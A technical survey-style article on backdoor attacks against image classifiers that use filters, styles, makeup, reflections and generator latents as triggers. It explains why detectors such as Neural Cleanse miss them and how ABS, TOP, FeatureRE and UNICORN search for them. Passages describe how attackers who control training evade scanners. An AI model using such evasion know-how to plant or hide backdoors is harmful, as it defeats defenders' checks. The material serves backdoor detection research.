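The team presented these figures as evidence that their sunset style leaves pictures more recognisable than an Instagram filter does, which holds for every model except the one trained on ImageNet. The figures also show a problem with measuring any filter backdoor, because a clean model that misclassifies a filtered image may happen to give it the backdoor's target label.

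How much this matters depends on how the errors are distributed across labels. Suppose a clean CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 65% of filtered images. If the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, each label gets about 7% of the images. If nearly all of them are classified as "ship", perhaps because bluish pictures look like the sea, a tester could measure an ASR of up to 65% for "ship" in a model that has no backdoor.

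The tester therefore needs to measure how often a clean model gives the same filtered images the target label, as a baseline. In an invented example, a clean model labels 300 of 1,000 filtered photos as ships, although none shows a ship, so the baseline is 30%. The suspect model labels 900 of them as ships, so its attack success rate (ASR) is 90%. The filter alone could account for 30 of those 90 percentage points.

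The corrected rate is the share of the remaining photos that the backdoor captured:

(ASR − baseline) / (1 − baseline) = (0.90 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.86

The clean model did not classify 700 of the 1,000 filtered photos as ships. The suspect model classified 900 as ships, and at most 300 of those can be photos that the clean model also called ships. At least 600 must therefore come from the other 700, which is 86%. A second suspect model with an ASR of 35% would have a corrected rate of only 7%. With 200 photos instead of 1,000, the gap between its 35% and the clean model's 30% could easily be chance.

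The choice of clean model also affects the comparison. On the same traffic signs, accuracy under the Instagram filter ranged from 16% to 42% depending on the network design. The best comparison is with several clean models of the same design, trained on similar data. A buyer who has only the finished model may have to use a public model with the same labels, which gives a rougher baseline.

Qi and colleagues published baselines for their patch. Clean models gave the target label to between 9% and 10% of patched CIFAR-10 images and to about 0.1% of patched ImageNet images. These figures are close to the target class's share of each dataset, which is one in ten for CIFAR-10 and one in a thousand for ImageNet. The test sets therefore probably included images from the target class, which the clean models labelled correctly. A patch hardly changes a clean model's predictions, so its baseline is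 little help in estimating a filter's.

A clean model's accuracy on filtered images puts a rough upper limit on how often the filter alone can produce the target label, even if that rate hasn't been measured. If the clean model labels 35% of filtered images correctly, it can assign the target label to at most about 65%. The ASRs near 100% in Liu and colleagues' tests are well above that, so their models must have learned the filters. An ASR of 60% on such images could come entirely from the filter, without a backdoor.

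Colour can also affect the ASR of smaller triggers. *Color Matters* (2026) tested backdoors in models that classify hair colour, using face masks and sunglasses as triggers. In attacks meant to make the model classify black hair as blond, changing the trigger from black to white raised the ASR from 84.7% to 91.7% for the mask and from 87.9% to 94.1% for the sunglasses. In the opposite direction, the black mask had the higher ASR, at 99.9% against 91.3% for the white one. The triggers worked better when their colour was closer to that of the target class. This may be partly because the colour would also push a clean model towards that class, and partly because the backdoored model learned the matching colour more easily. A clean-model baseline would help to separate the two effects.

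### The sunset style and the purple shortcut

The Nashville and Gotham filters apply fixed adjustments, whereas Cheng and colleagues generated their sunset style with an image-to-image design called CycleGAN. It learns from two unpaired collections of pictures, in this case the ordinary training images and photos taken at sunrise or sunset. One network learns to give ordinary pictures the sunset look, and a second learns to turn them back. Training penalises differences between the original picture and the restored one, which keeps the content recognisable.

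The attacker keeps the first network secret and uses it as the trigger. A defender who finds a few triggered images can't infer a formula for the trigger from them, because the network may warm the colours of the sky in one picture and darken the foreground in another.

Data poisoning alone planted the style more reliably on some datasets than on others. On CIFAR-10, the team altered 2% of the training images, and the ASR was about 98% with all three networks. It was 99% or slightly higher on traffic signs and ImageNet, but only 85% and 92% on the two face-recognition models, even though the team altered a larger share of the face images. The face models also lost about 2.5 points of clean accuracy, while none of the others lost a full point.

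Correcting for the baseline changes these results only slightly. The face model with an ASR of 85% had labelled 81% of sunset-style faces correctly before the attack, so its baseline could be at most about 19%. Even then, the corrected rate would be about 82%.

The sunset style changes pictures in many ways, but the team found that ordinary training had taught the models to rely on its purplish tint, which alone was enough to separate triggered images from clean ones. A plain colour filter that made pictures purplish set off the same backdoor. ABS, which can search for simple colour transformations, recovered an equivalent filter and flagged five of the nine models.

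*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) calls such substitutes "alternative triggers". It treats a classifier as two parts, one that turns the image into internal features and one that picks a label from them. A trigger works by moving images into a region of feature values that leads to the target label. Any other change that moves images into the same region is an alternative trigger, however different it looks. The purple tint fits this definition. A scanner that recovers it has found evidence of the backdoor but not the attacker's trigger, so a defender who then searches the training data for purple-tinted pictures may be looking for the wrong thing.

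An attacker who controls training can steer a model away from such simple cues. When Cheng and colleagues did this, their models evaded all three scanners they tried; the detailed results are in an appendix and a code repository. Someone who can only poison the data cannot choose which part of a style the model learns, so the resulting backdoor may be simpler, and easier to find, than the trigger suggests.

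### Face filters, expressions and makeup

People already apply filters to portraits, so a filter is an obvious trigger for a backdoor in face recognition. *FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) tested four filters from FaceApp, a popular photo app, on pictures of ten celebrities. Each backdoor was meant to make the model mistake one particular person for another when the first person's picture had the filter applied.

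| Filter | Share of the image changed | ASR, 10% poisoning | ASR, 15% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old age | 88.4 | 70.0 | 85.0 |
| Young age | 78.7 | 66.7 | 94.7 |
| Makeup | 79.9 | 58.3 | 68.4 |
| Smile | 77.7 | 81.8 | 89.5 |

The filters changed most of the image but left it looking much the same. Perceptual hashes of the filtered and original pictures were 94% to 97% similar, compared with 53% for two different photos of the same person. Clean accuracy stayed above 90%, as the team required.

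The ASRs are much lower than those of Nashville and Gotham, and less certain. Three of the figures at 15% poisoning match 18, 17 and 13 successes out of 19, so the test sets were probably very small. In a test set of 19, one more success would raise the ASR by about five percentage points. The team also lists no clean-model baseline for these rates. A clean model's errors would inflate them only if it mistook one specific person for another, which is less likely than a filter pushing images in general towards one label. However, an ageing filter could still make one person look more like another.

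The smile filter worked best at the lower poisoning rate, and Sarkar and colleagues suggest that its very white teeth make a strong trigger. If so, the model may have learned to detect a small bright area, as with a patch, even though the filter altered 78% of the picture. The cue a model learns can differ greatly in size from the trigger itself, as with the purple tint.

The team then tested real facial expressions as triggers, with border control in mind. Officers may ask travellers to remove glasses or a hat, but they usually give no instructions about raising an eyebrow. At a poisoning rate of 50%, a natural smile succeeded 90% of the time, a slightly open mouth 80%, arched eyebrows 70% and narrowed eyes 60%. Each figure comes from only ten test images, so the results show that the attack can work but not how reliably. The attack also required many altered images. The two poisoning rates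 tested, 33% and 50%, appear to be shares of the target person's pictures rather than of the whole training set.

In *MakeupAttack*, Sun, Jing and colleagues (2024) argue that FaceHack's filters were not very effective, and give three reasons why faces are difficult for attackers. People notice small changes to a face. Photos of one person vary so much in lighting and pose that a model can overlook a subtle trigger. Faces are also so alike that poisoned examples can easily damage the model's accuracy on clean images. The last two reasons would also help explain why the sunset style did worst on faces.

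Sun and colleagues' own trigger is a makeup style, which a network copies from a reference photo onto each face. During training, the attack selects the reference that best suits each picture, so the makeup varies across the altered images. This variety is meant to stop the images from forming a separate group in the model's activations. When the attacker uses the backdoor, the makeup comes from the reference selected most often during training. They report that the attack worked on two face datasets and got past existing defences.

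They describe an attacker who can only poison data and query the model. But their procedure repeatedly adjusts the makeup network using internal features of the model being trained, which an outsider could not normally see. A defender who trains a model privately on images from untrusted sources is therefore less exposed to the full attack than that description suggests. An attacker could still use the simpler version, in which the makeup network is prepared in advance.

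### Reflections, warping and triggers inside image generators

Two other well-known triggers alter the whole image without using a colour filter. Refool adds what looks like a faint reflection in a pane of glass. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, clean models labelled only 41% to 67% of images with reflections correctly, so Refool's ASR needs a baseline too. WaNet bends the image slightly, moving its contents instead of recolouring them.

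More recent work has moved the trigger inside an image generator. Developers who have too few training pictures sometimes use a generator to make more. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) targets this practice with Stable Diffusion. This generator works on a compressed description of an image, called a latent representation, and converts it into pixels at the end. The attack changes the latent representation partway through generation, once the rough content of the picture is set. The remaining steps make the change harder to see.

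The trigger is the same in the latent representation of every altered image, but it can look different in each finished picture, as the sunset style does. The attack is also clean-label, so the labels are correct. The risk is greatest for a developer who buys or downloads generated training images, because they may carry a trigger even if every original photo was clean.

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) finds that triggers that are harder to see, including those generated differently for each image, are often more likely to fail when the image is heavily altered. The sunset style held up better than this pattern suggests, at least against mild changes. On two traffic-sign models, its ASR stayed at 97% or higher when Cheng and colleagues raised or lowered the brightness, saturation or contrast by 20%.

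## Why a search for a small patch misses whole-image triggers

A defender who has only the finished model can still search it for a trigger. In trigger inversion, an optimiser looks for a change to the input that makes the model give many different images the same label. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) designed a search that assumes a trigger covers little of the image, so it works well on small patches.

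### How Neural Cleanse works

Neural Cleanse needs the model and a set of correctly labelled clean images. Making a clean traffic-sign model classify every sign as a stop sign normally takes a large change to each image. If the model has a backdoor for that label, adding the trigger is enough. The smallest change that works for the target label is therefore no larger than the trigger, and should be much smaller than the change needed for any other label.

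The method takes each label y in turn and looks for the mask m and pattern t that minimise

L(y, f((1 − m)·x + m·t)) + λ·|m|

averaged over the clean images x. The expression inside f is the patch formula from earlier, and f is the model. L is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gives label y a high probability. |m| is the sum of all the mask values, with one value per pixel for all three colours. The weight λ sets how heavily the search penalises a large mask. The optimiser adjusts the mask and pattern in small steps, and the method changes λ along the way so that more than 99% of the clean images end up with label y.

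This produces one mask sum s for each label. To find labels with unusually small masks, the method takes the median of the sums and measures how far each sum lies from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation (MAD). Each label then gets an anomaly index:

index = |s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation for normally distributed data. The method flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask sum is below the median.

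Suppose a model has ten labels with mask sums of 15, 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 and 110. The median is 82.5 and the MAD is 12.5, so the label with the sum of 15 has an index of 67.5 / 18.5, or about 3.6, and the method flags it. If that label's sum were 50, it would still be the smallest of the ten, but its index would be only about 1.8 and the model would pass.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models. In four, the trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image, and in the other two it covered 7%. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while the matching clean models stayed below 2. Replacing the white square with randomly coloured pixels did not prevent detection. There were some false alarms, including 23 on a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels.

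### What the size penalty does to an overlay

An overlay at a ratio of 0.2 is the same as a mask of 0.2 at every pixel, so the search could find it in principle, but the size penalty makes the search favour smaller masks.

A 32×32 image has 1,024 pixels. The table gives the mask sums of several triggers on an image of that size.

| Trigger | Mask sum | Mask sum as a share of the image |
|---|---|---|
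| 4×4 patch | 16 | 1.6% |
| 8×8 patch | 64 | 6.3% |
| 14×14 patch | 196 | 19.1% |
| Overlay, ratio 0.02 | 20.5 | 2% |
| Overlay, ratio 0.1 | 102.4 | 10% |
| Overlay, ratio 0.2 | 204.8 | 20% |

The penalty is the same for an overlay at a ratio of 0.2 as for an opaque patch covering a fifth of the image, even though a person may hardly notice the overlay.

Suppose λ is 0.01 and the model gives the target label a probability of 0.99 under either trigger, which makes L about 0.01. The total loss is then 0.17 for the 4×4 patch and 2.06 for the overlay. The target class may also have a natural feature, such as an aeroplane's wing, that works when pasted onto other images with a mask sum of 80. Its total loss would be 0.81, so the search would return the wing rather than the full overlay. The target label's mask would then be about as large as those of the other labels, so no label would stand out.

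Even when the trigger is a patch, the search can recover a different pattern. Liu and colleagues planted a yellow rectangle as the trigger for "airplane" in a CIFAR-10 model. Depending on the random starting point, Neural Cleanse recovered either something close to the rectangle (60% of runs) or a pattern that looked like a wing (40%).

Wang, Yao and colleagues also tested how large a trigger could become before their method missed it. On 32×32 traffic signs, they enlarged a white square from 4×4 to 16×16 pixels. Beyond 14×14, or 19% of the image, the target label's mask was no longer unusually small. The limit was 18% for handwritten digits but 39% for a face-recognition model. The team attributes the difference to the number of labels, because clean labels tend to need larger masks in models with more labels. An overlay at 0.2 has the same mask sum as a solid square covering 20% of the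 image, so it would exceed the limit on the digits and signs but not on the faces.

A very faint overlay has a small mask sum, but this helps the search only if the model responds reliably to the overlay at that strength. In the face-recognition experiments described earlier, networks trained on the Hello Kitty overlay at a ratio of 0.02 needed a stronger overlay to reach a high ASR, so the search would also have to increase the mask to reach its 99% target.

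### When a smaller change is enough

The mask sum of the full overlay is only an upper limit, because the search can return any pattern that sets off the backdoor, even if it isn't the whole trigger.

Using a piece of the overlay at full strength can reduce the mask sum. An opaque piece covering 51 pixels has a mask sum of 51, a quarter of the sum for the full overlay at 0.2, but it also contains only a quarter as much of the pattern in total. If the model responds equally to every part of the overlay, concentrating the pattern in one place doesn't lower the mask sum needed to trigger the backdoor. A small piece may be enough, however, if the model relies mainly on one part, such as the cartoon's outline.

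The search can also choose stronger colours than the attacker did. An overlay with opacity 0.2 and a pattern value of 150 raises a pixel of 100 to 110. A white pattern, with value 255, can do the same with a mask value of only about 0.065. The two overlays affect other pixels differently, since the original darkens a pixel of 200 by 10 and the white one brightens it by about 3.5, but an inexact match may still trigger the backdoor.

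On a face-recognition model with a square trigger, Wang, Yao and colleagues recovered a much smaller substitute in a different part of the image. Its mask sum was 311, compared with 3,481 for the attacker's trigger. They think the smaller pattern worked because the attacker had tuned the model around specific neurons, which let a wider range of patterns set off the backdoor. On a traffic-sign model backdoored through ordinary data poisoning, the recovered mask had a sum of 14.7, only slightly below the original 16. A defender can't know in advance how much smaller the substitute will be.

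Published tests on overlays have had mixed results. In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested Neural Cleanse on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text. They adapted CLIP to ten datasets by training a small added network, and planted an overlay backdoor in each version. The average attack success rate was 99.7% on the classes used in training. Neural Cleanse flagged the target class in only two of the ten models, and it wrongly flagged 24 of the 434 other classes.

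On the Caltech101 dataset, the recovered mask for the overlay's target class had a sum of only about 575, while the largest mask for any other class summed to about 20,200. CLIP's input images have 224×224 pixels, so a uniform mask of 0.2 would sum to about 10,000. A much smaller change was therefore enough to set off the backdoor. The sum alone does not show whether this change was a fragment of the overlay or a very thin layer of stronger colour.

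The poor overall result may be due more to this kind of CLIP model than to overlays. Neural Cleanse also missed all ten backdoors whose trigger changed only about 3% of the pixels, although that trigger often failed. Pixel Backdoor, a related method that penalises the number of changed pixels instead of the mask sum, flagged all ten overlay targets, with eight false alarms. A preference for small triggers therefore does not by itself make an overlay undetectable.

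An earlier paper, *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019), reports that Neural Cleanse detected near-invisible triggers that worked on images of every class. It attributes the detection to a shortcut the search found in the model's decision boundary, the dividing line between labels. Neural Cleanse missed the triggers that worked on only one class, but this is a separate weakness, because the standard search looks for a change that works on all classes at once.

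### Why some filters are outside the search space

The search may also fail on a filter because no allowed mask and pattern, whatever the mask's size, can reproduce a filter that raises contrast or turns a picture grey.

A fixed mask m and pattern t can't reproduce a filter that raises contrast by a factor of 1.2. If the pixel at one position has a value of 60 in one photo and 200 in another, the filter increases the difference from 140 to 168. The mask and pattern multiply both values by 1 − m and add the same amount, m·t, to each, so the difference becomes (1 − m) × 140. Since m is between 0 and 1, this can't exceed 140.

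A mask of 1 could reproduce one filtered photo exactly by using that filtered photo as the pattern, but it would turn every other photo into the same picture. If the filter moves values away from 128 and the pixel's average value across the photos is 128, a mask of 0 gives the lowest squared error, which means leaving the photos unchanged.

A grey filter mixes colours, which a fixed mask and pattern cannot do. If the filter averages red, green and blue, a pixel of (100, 100, 100) keeps its red value of 100, while a pixel of (100, 200, 240) gets a new red value of 180. At a given position, a fixed mask and pattern must give both pixels the same new red value, even if each colour has its own mask.

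Neural Cleanse may still find a filter backdoor if the model has learned to rely on something simpler than the full filter, such as the purplish tint in the sunset-style attack. The mask formula can represent a tint as an overlay of a single colour, but the size penalty applies again if the model responds only when the tint covers most of the image. In *UNICORN*, Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 models. The triggers it recovered worked on 91% of images for an overlay but on only 64% to 74% for three Instagram filters.

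A failed search looks like a normal one to the person running it, because Neural Cleanse finds some mask and pattern for nearly every label, even in a clean model. In Jindal and colleagues' tests on Caltech101, the recovered triggers for the target classes worked more than 99% of the time, and so did the one for the same class in the clean model. If the method can't represent the attacker's filter, the defender still gets a full list of masks, and when none of them is unusually small, the result looks the same as it would for a clean model.

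### How many filter backdoors Neural Cleanse found

Liu and colleagues compared Neural Cleanse with their own scanner, ABS, which examines individual neurons. They used the Nashville and Gotham models described earlier, six for each network design. The "pixel-space" models had patches or faint added patterns as triggers. They ran Neural Cleanse five times and averaged the results. They counted a model as detected if the flagged labels included the real target, even if other labels were wrongly flagged too.

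The table gives the percentage of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse detected.

| Dataset and network | Pixel-space, one image per label | Filter, one image per label | Pixel-space, full training set | Filter, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 22 | 17 | 67 | 17 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 27 | 17 | 60 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 7 | 17 | 73 | 17 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 7 | 17 | 73 | 17 |
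| GTSRB, NiN | 22 | 17 | 78 | 22 |
| GTSRB, VGG | 22 | 17 | 60 | 33 |
| GTSRB, ResNet110 | 33 | 17 | 67 | 33 |

With the full training set, Neural Cleanse detected 60% to 78% of the pixel-space backdoors but only 17% to 33% of the filter backdoors. Adding images improved detection much more for the pixel-space backdoors, as one would expect if the filters were outside the search space.

The filter figures are very rough because they come from only six models, so 17% is one model and 33% is two. Some detections may also have been luck, since flagging one of CIFAR-10's ten labels at random would pick the target label 10% of the time.

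For the same networks, Liu and colleagues report 97% to 100% for ABS on filters and 98% to 100% on pixel-space triggers. These figures are the average rates at which the triggers ABS recovered sent clean images to the target label, not detection rates. A scanner could score 98% on this measure and still fail to tell backdoored models from clean ones, if the triggers it recovered from clean models worked nearly as well. In some clean CIFAR-10 models, ABS recovered "triggers" that worked on 80% of the images. Comparing Neural Cleanse's results on the two kinds of trigger is more reliable, because both use the same measure.

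Even the pixel-space results are worse than Neural Cleanse's results on small patches. Most of the pixel-space triggers covered about 6% of the image. When Liu and colleagues varied the trigger size in a separate test on CIFAR-10 with a VGG network, Neural Cleanse detected every backdoor with a trigger covering up to 4% of the image, 40% of those at 6%, and none above that.

These limits are far below the 18% and 39% that Wang, Yao and colleagues found. The number of labels can't fully explain the gap, because the handwritten-digit model with the 18% limit also had ten labels. So a defender should not rely on a single size limit taken from a paper. Measured by mask sum, an overlay at 0.2 is at least three times as large as the triggers that Neural Cleanse began to miss in the CIFAR-10 test.

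In tests by Liu and colleagues with one image per label, changing the settings of Neural Cleanse helped it detect more filter backdoors but also made it wrongly flag more clean models. On ResNet models, a higher learning rate, which makes the optimiser take larger steps, raised the detection of filter backdoors from 17% to 67%, but the share of clean models that it correctly passed fell from 85% to 70%. On NiN models, adding altered copies of the existing images raised filter detection from 17% to 33%, but the share of clean models that passed fell from 85% to 40%.

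### Later scanners that keep the small-patch assumption

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes Neural Cleanse and similar defences as searches for the smallest adversarial patch, one that makes a model misclassify any image it appears on. Such patches exist for clean models too. The defences therefore depend on these patches being large in clean models and small in backdoored ones, an assumption that the paper notes their makers never stated.

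Some later methods made this assumption stronger. In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce Neural Cleanse's false alarms and improve its results when a patch varies in size, shape or position. They noticed that false triggers were often very large or scattered across the image, so they penalised both. They also limited their work to geometric shapes and common symbols in a corner of the image, and excluded irregular triggers such as watermarks. They reasoned that a trigger in the middle could cover the object a person would look at. However, a transparent overlay can cover the middle and leave the object visible.

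The size term in TABOR's final score penalises overlays even more heavily, because it counts every pixel where the recovered trigger has a value above zero, however faint. On a 32×32 image, a 4×4 patch counts as 16 pixels and an overlay with no black areas counts as 1,024. This makes the overlay 64 times as large as the patch, compared with about 13 times by mask sum.

Other work made the search faster. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Neural Cleanse needs more than 55 hours to scan an ImageNet model for a backdoor that works on every class. The paper's scanner, K-Arm, uses Neural Cleanse's mask formula and size penalty. After two rounds on each label, it spends most of its time on the labels whose triggers are small or shrinking quickly, instead of optimising every label to the end. The other labels may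 still be selected later.

K-Arm had 31% better accuracy than Neural Cleanse on the models in TrojAI, a US government competition for backdoor scanners. But Shen and colleagues say K-Arm does not cover large triggers or filter triggers. Its scheduling could also make an overlay harder to find, because the scanner would spend less time on a target label whose mask stays large. A good competition result for K-Arm is therefore evidence about small triggers and gives little reassurance to a buyer worried about filters.

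*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) extends Neural Cleanse with a second mask, which acts on the model's internal features and estimates which of them belong naturally to the class. This could help to distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature such as an aeroplane's wing. But the method still searches for a fixed pattern and an image mask with values from 0 to 1, and still treats a small image mask as the evidence of a backdoor.

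## Searching a model for a transformation instead of a patch

A scanner can find a filter trigger only if its search includes transformations of the whole image. But a search without limits will find a "trigger" in any model. For example, it could replace each picture with a photo of an aeroplane, which a clean model would correctly label "aeroplane". The search therefore needs limits that exclude such changes but still allow the attacker's filter.

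### ABS: one neuron and one layer

Liu and colleagues' scanner, ABS, tests how individual neurons affect a model's output. It runs the model on a clean image, then raises and lowers one neuron's activation while holding the other neurons in that layer at the values they had for the image, and records how each label's score changes. Liu and colleagues expect a backdoored model to represent the trigger in one or a few neurons, so setting such a neuron to the right value should produce the target label whatever the image shows. In their illustration, a neuron has an activation of 20 on an ordinary picture. Raising it to about 70 lifts the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2, and the model labels the picture a car.

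Neurons that respond to ordinary features can also raise a label's output, so ABS ranks the candidate neurons. For each neuron and label, it takes the smallest increase across the available images, because a trigger should work on all of them. The neuron's score is the highest label's increase minus the second-highest, and a higher score is more suspicious. Suppose one neuron raises "deer" by 5 and "horse" by 4, while another raises "car" by 4 and its next-highest label by 0.5. The first neuron scores 1 and the second scores 3.5. ABS normally keeps the ten highest-scoring neurons.

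For each of these neurons, ABS looks for a change to the image that activates it while disturbing the rest of its layer as little as possible. When ABS searches for a filter, it computes each new pixel value from the old value and the maximum, minimum and average of the values around it. In simplified form:

x' = w₁·x + w₂·max(x) + w₃·min(x) + w₄·avg(x)

The optimiser fits the weights. For example, weights of 1.5, 0, 0 and −0.5 sharpen the picture. A pixel of 120 in an area that averages 100 becomes 1.5 × 120 − 0.5 × 100 = 130. If the weights also combine the three colours, the formula can turn a picture black and white. To stop the search from destroying the picture, ABS rewards a high structural similarity score (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 when they are identical.

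ABS needs the model's weights and one clean image per label. On the Nashville and Gotham models described earlier, the filters it recovered worked on 90% to 100% of the test images. ABS fits the filter on 30% of the images and tests it on the rest. For CIFAR-10, that leaves seven of the ten images for testing, so each one changes the rate by about 14 percentage points.

ABS also recovers triggers for 100 randomly chosen neurons and flags the model if a suspicious neuron's trigger works unusually well by comparison. Later papers give a better idea of how well ABS detects filter backdoors, because the success rates above are not detection rates.

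Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023), some of whom helped create ABS, ran one such test in *BEAGLE*. For each kind of trigger, they mixed 20 backdoored models with 20 clean ones, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With its filter setting, ABS classified 90% of the models correctly when the trigger was Nashville, but only 60% when it was Toaster, another Instagram filter. They explain that a linear formula can represent Nashville but not every other filter. The filter setting also lowered ABS's accuracy on patches from 93% to 80%. A defender who doesn't know the kind of trigger would therefore have to run ABS with both settings.

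The Toaster result shows the weakness of the one-layer assumption, that a single step of weighted sums can reproduce the attacker's filter. ABS also assumes that stimulating one neuron is enough to reveal the backdoor. If several neurons had to act together, ABS would have to test combinations, and a layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs.

Liu and colleagues tried to break the one-neuron assumption by training models in three ways that spread the backdoor over more neurons. ABS still detected all of them, but it had to examine 40 neurons in each model instead of 10. The training described earlier, which hid the sunset-style backdoor from ABS, was more effective.

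ABS took 82 minutes to scan an ImageNet model and about five hours to scan a face-recognition model with 2,622 labels. Neural Cleanse had not finished scanning the face model after 96 hours.

### TOP: a filter that works on other images

*TOP* (Huster and Ekwedike, 2021) uses a different sign of a backdoor: whether a small change that makes the model misclassify one image also works on others. An optimiser can usually find such a change for a given image, but in a clean model it often fails on other images. In a backdoored model, the trigger works on nearly every image, and the optimiser is likely to find a change close to it.

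TOP computes a change for each clean image and applies each change to every image, so 20 images give 400 trials. It then measures the "fool concentration", the share of trials in which the prediction switches to the most common new label. If the prediction switches to "ship" in 240 of the 400 trials, and no other label gains more, the fool concentration is 0.6. TOP computes each change only to move an image away from its current label, so it doesn't have to test each possible target label separately.

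To find filters, TOP uses the formula

x' = x + w∗x

where w is a small grid of weights and ∗ stands for convolution. For each pixel, convolution multiplies the pixel and its neighbours by the weights and adds up the results, using the same weights everywhere in the image. A grid with 0.2 in the centre and zeros elsewhere multiplies every value by 1.2.

TOP limits the size of w instead of the size of the change to the image. For example, a grid w with a single weight of 0.2 raises a pixel of 200 by 40. A search that could change every pixel independently by 40 could add enough noise to make many clean models fail too. Limiting w allows large changes as long as they follow one simple rule across the picture. But the rule is linear, so it could only approximate a filter that brightens dark areas and darkens light ones along a curve.

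The defender needs the model's weights, a small set of clean images, and some models known to be clean or backdoored. TOP repeats the search at many strengths, and a simple classifier trained on the known models combines the results into a probability that the model is backdoored.

Huster and Ekwedike report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. On models from two rounds of the TrojAI competition, the AUC was 0.86 and 0.79 for Instagram filters, and 0.89 and 0.90 for patches. The AUC fell to around 0.75 when the known models came from a different round than the models being tested.

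Another test used ten CIFAR-10 models, half of them trained with a Gotham backdoor. The filter search alone reached an AUC of 0.92, but adding a search for changes to a few pixels lowered it to 0.84. With only ten models, this difference may be due to chance.

### FeatureRE: a patch on the internal features

Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), moved the mask from the image to the activations. Their method, FeatureRE, splits the network at its last convolutional layer. The first part turns an image into activations a, and the second part turns the activations into a label. FeatureRE then searches for a mask m and a pattern t such that the changed activations

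(1 − m)·a + m·t

lead to the target label. This is the patch formula again, applied to features instead of pixels.

The method relies on the idea that a working trigger overrides the content of the picture. Some activations must therefore take particular values whenever the trigger is present, and these values must determine the label regardless of the other activations. The team examined models with six kinds of trigger, including a filter, and found that the activations most closely tied to the backdoor had similar values for most triggered images. A filter that changes every pixel can therefore act like a small patch inside the network, holding some activations at similar values from image to image.

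Pixels have a natural range from 0 to 255, but activations don't, so a search over activations alone could settle on values that no real image produces. FeatureRE avoids this by training an image-to-image network at the same time. This network alters each clean image, and t is the average of the masked activations that the altered images produce. By default the search has these limits:

- The mask may cover at most 5% of the features.
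- The altered image must stay close to the original, with a mean squared error of at most 0.15 on the scale the model uses for its inputs.
- The masked activations must be similar across the altered images, with a standard deviation of at most 0.25.

FeatureRE flags the model if the recovered pattern sends more than 80% of the clean images' activations to the target label. The method needs the model's weights and ten clean images per class, and its accuracy fell noticeably with fewer images.

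The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 models that each scanner classified correctly. Each column covers 20 backdoored and 20 clean models. DeepInspect is an earlier scanner that uses a generative network to reconstruct triggers.

| Scanner | Patch | Filter | Warping (WaNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 95 | 83 | 78 |
| DeepInspect | 95 | 60 | 73 |
| TABOR | 93 | 55 | 50 |
| K-Arm | 100 | 50 | 73 |
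| FeatureRE | 98 | 93 | 93 |

K-Arm made no errors on patch backdoors but flagged none of the filter models, which its makers had warned it does not cover. FeatureRE found 18 of the 20 filter backdoors and raised one false alarm. Its accuracy averaged 93% across the main tests, which also included handwritten digits and traffic signs. In a smaller test with a wave pattern across the whole image, it found all ten backdoors, again with one false alarm.

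The recovered mask can also help repair a model. Reversing the sign of the masked activations reduced the average attack success rate from about 97% to 0.26%. For the filter backdoors, the rate fell from 99.0% to 0.29%, and clean accuracy was almost unchanged.

An attacker who knows the method and controls training can weaken it. The team trained patch-backdoored models with a penalty that tied the trigger's activations to those of ordinary content. This reduced FeatureRE's accuracy from 98% to 65%, but it also reduced the models' accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4%.

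### UNICORN: finding a space where the trigger is simple

UNICORN, by Wang and colleagues, a team that overlaps with FeatureRE's, instead uses the idea that a trigger that looks complicated in pixels may be simple if the image is written in another form. For example, a picture can be stored as one brightness value and two colour values per pixel. A grey filter then only has to set the colour values to zero before the picture is converted back to red, green and blue, so in this form the filter is a fixed pattern with a fixed mask.

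UNICORN's formula is

x' = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·t)

where φ converts the image into another form and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this becomes the ordinary patch formula. The defender doesn't know which form suits the attacker's filter, so UNICORN trains two networks to act as φ and φ⁻¹ while it searches for m and t.

Two trainable networks could produce almost any change, so UNICORN sets four limits. Converting an image and then converting it back must return nearly the same image. The mask may cover at most 10% of the converted image, whereas in the grey example it covers two thirds of the values. The SSIM between the original and altered images must exceed 0.85. Finally, the model must still give the target label when UNICORN combines the part of the activations that carries the recovered trigger with the remaining activations from other clean images.

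The team compared UNICORN with four scanners that use the pixel formula, including TOPO, which adds a preference about the trigger's shape. The table shows the percentage of test images on which the recovered triggers worked in ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Attacker's trigger | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | TABOR | TOPO | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.4 | 89.5 | 94.6 | 92.5 | 99.6 |
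| Overlay | 90.8 | 88.2 | 90.3 | 91.7 | 99.7 |
| Wave pattern | 89.7 | 91.3 | 86.9 | 89.3 | 99.2 |
| 1977 filter | 63.6 | 65.3 | 68.7 | 69.9 | 96.5 |
| Kelvin filter | 67.5 | 63.5 | 65.0 | 67.2 | 94.6 |
| Moon filter | 73.9 | 72.9 | 68.0 | 70.9 | 97.5 |
| Warping | 61.9 | 62.5 | 64.9 | 62.1 | 99.95 |
| Reduced colour depth | 55.8 | 59.8 | 49.0 | 60.2 | 99.3 |

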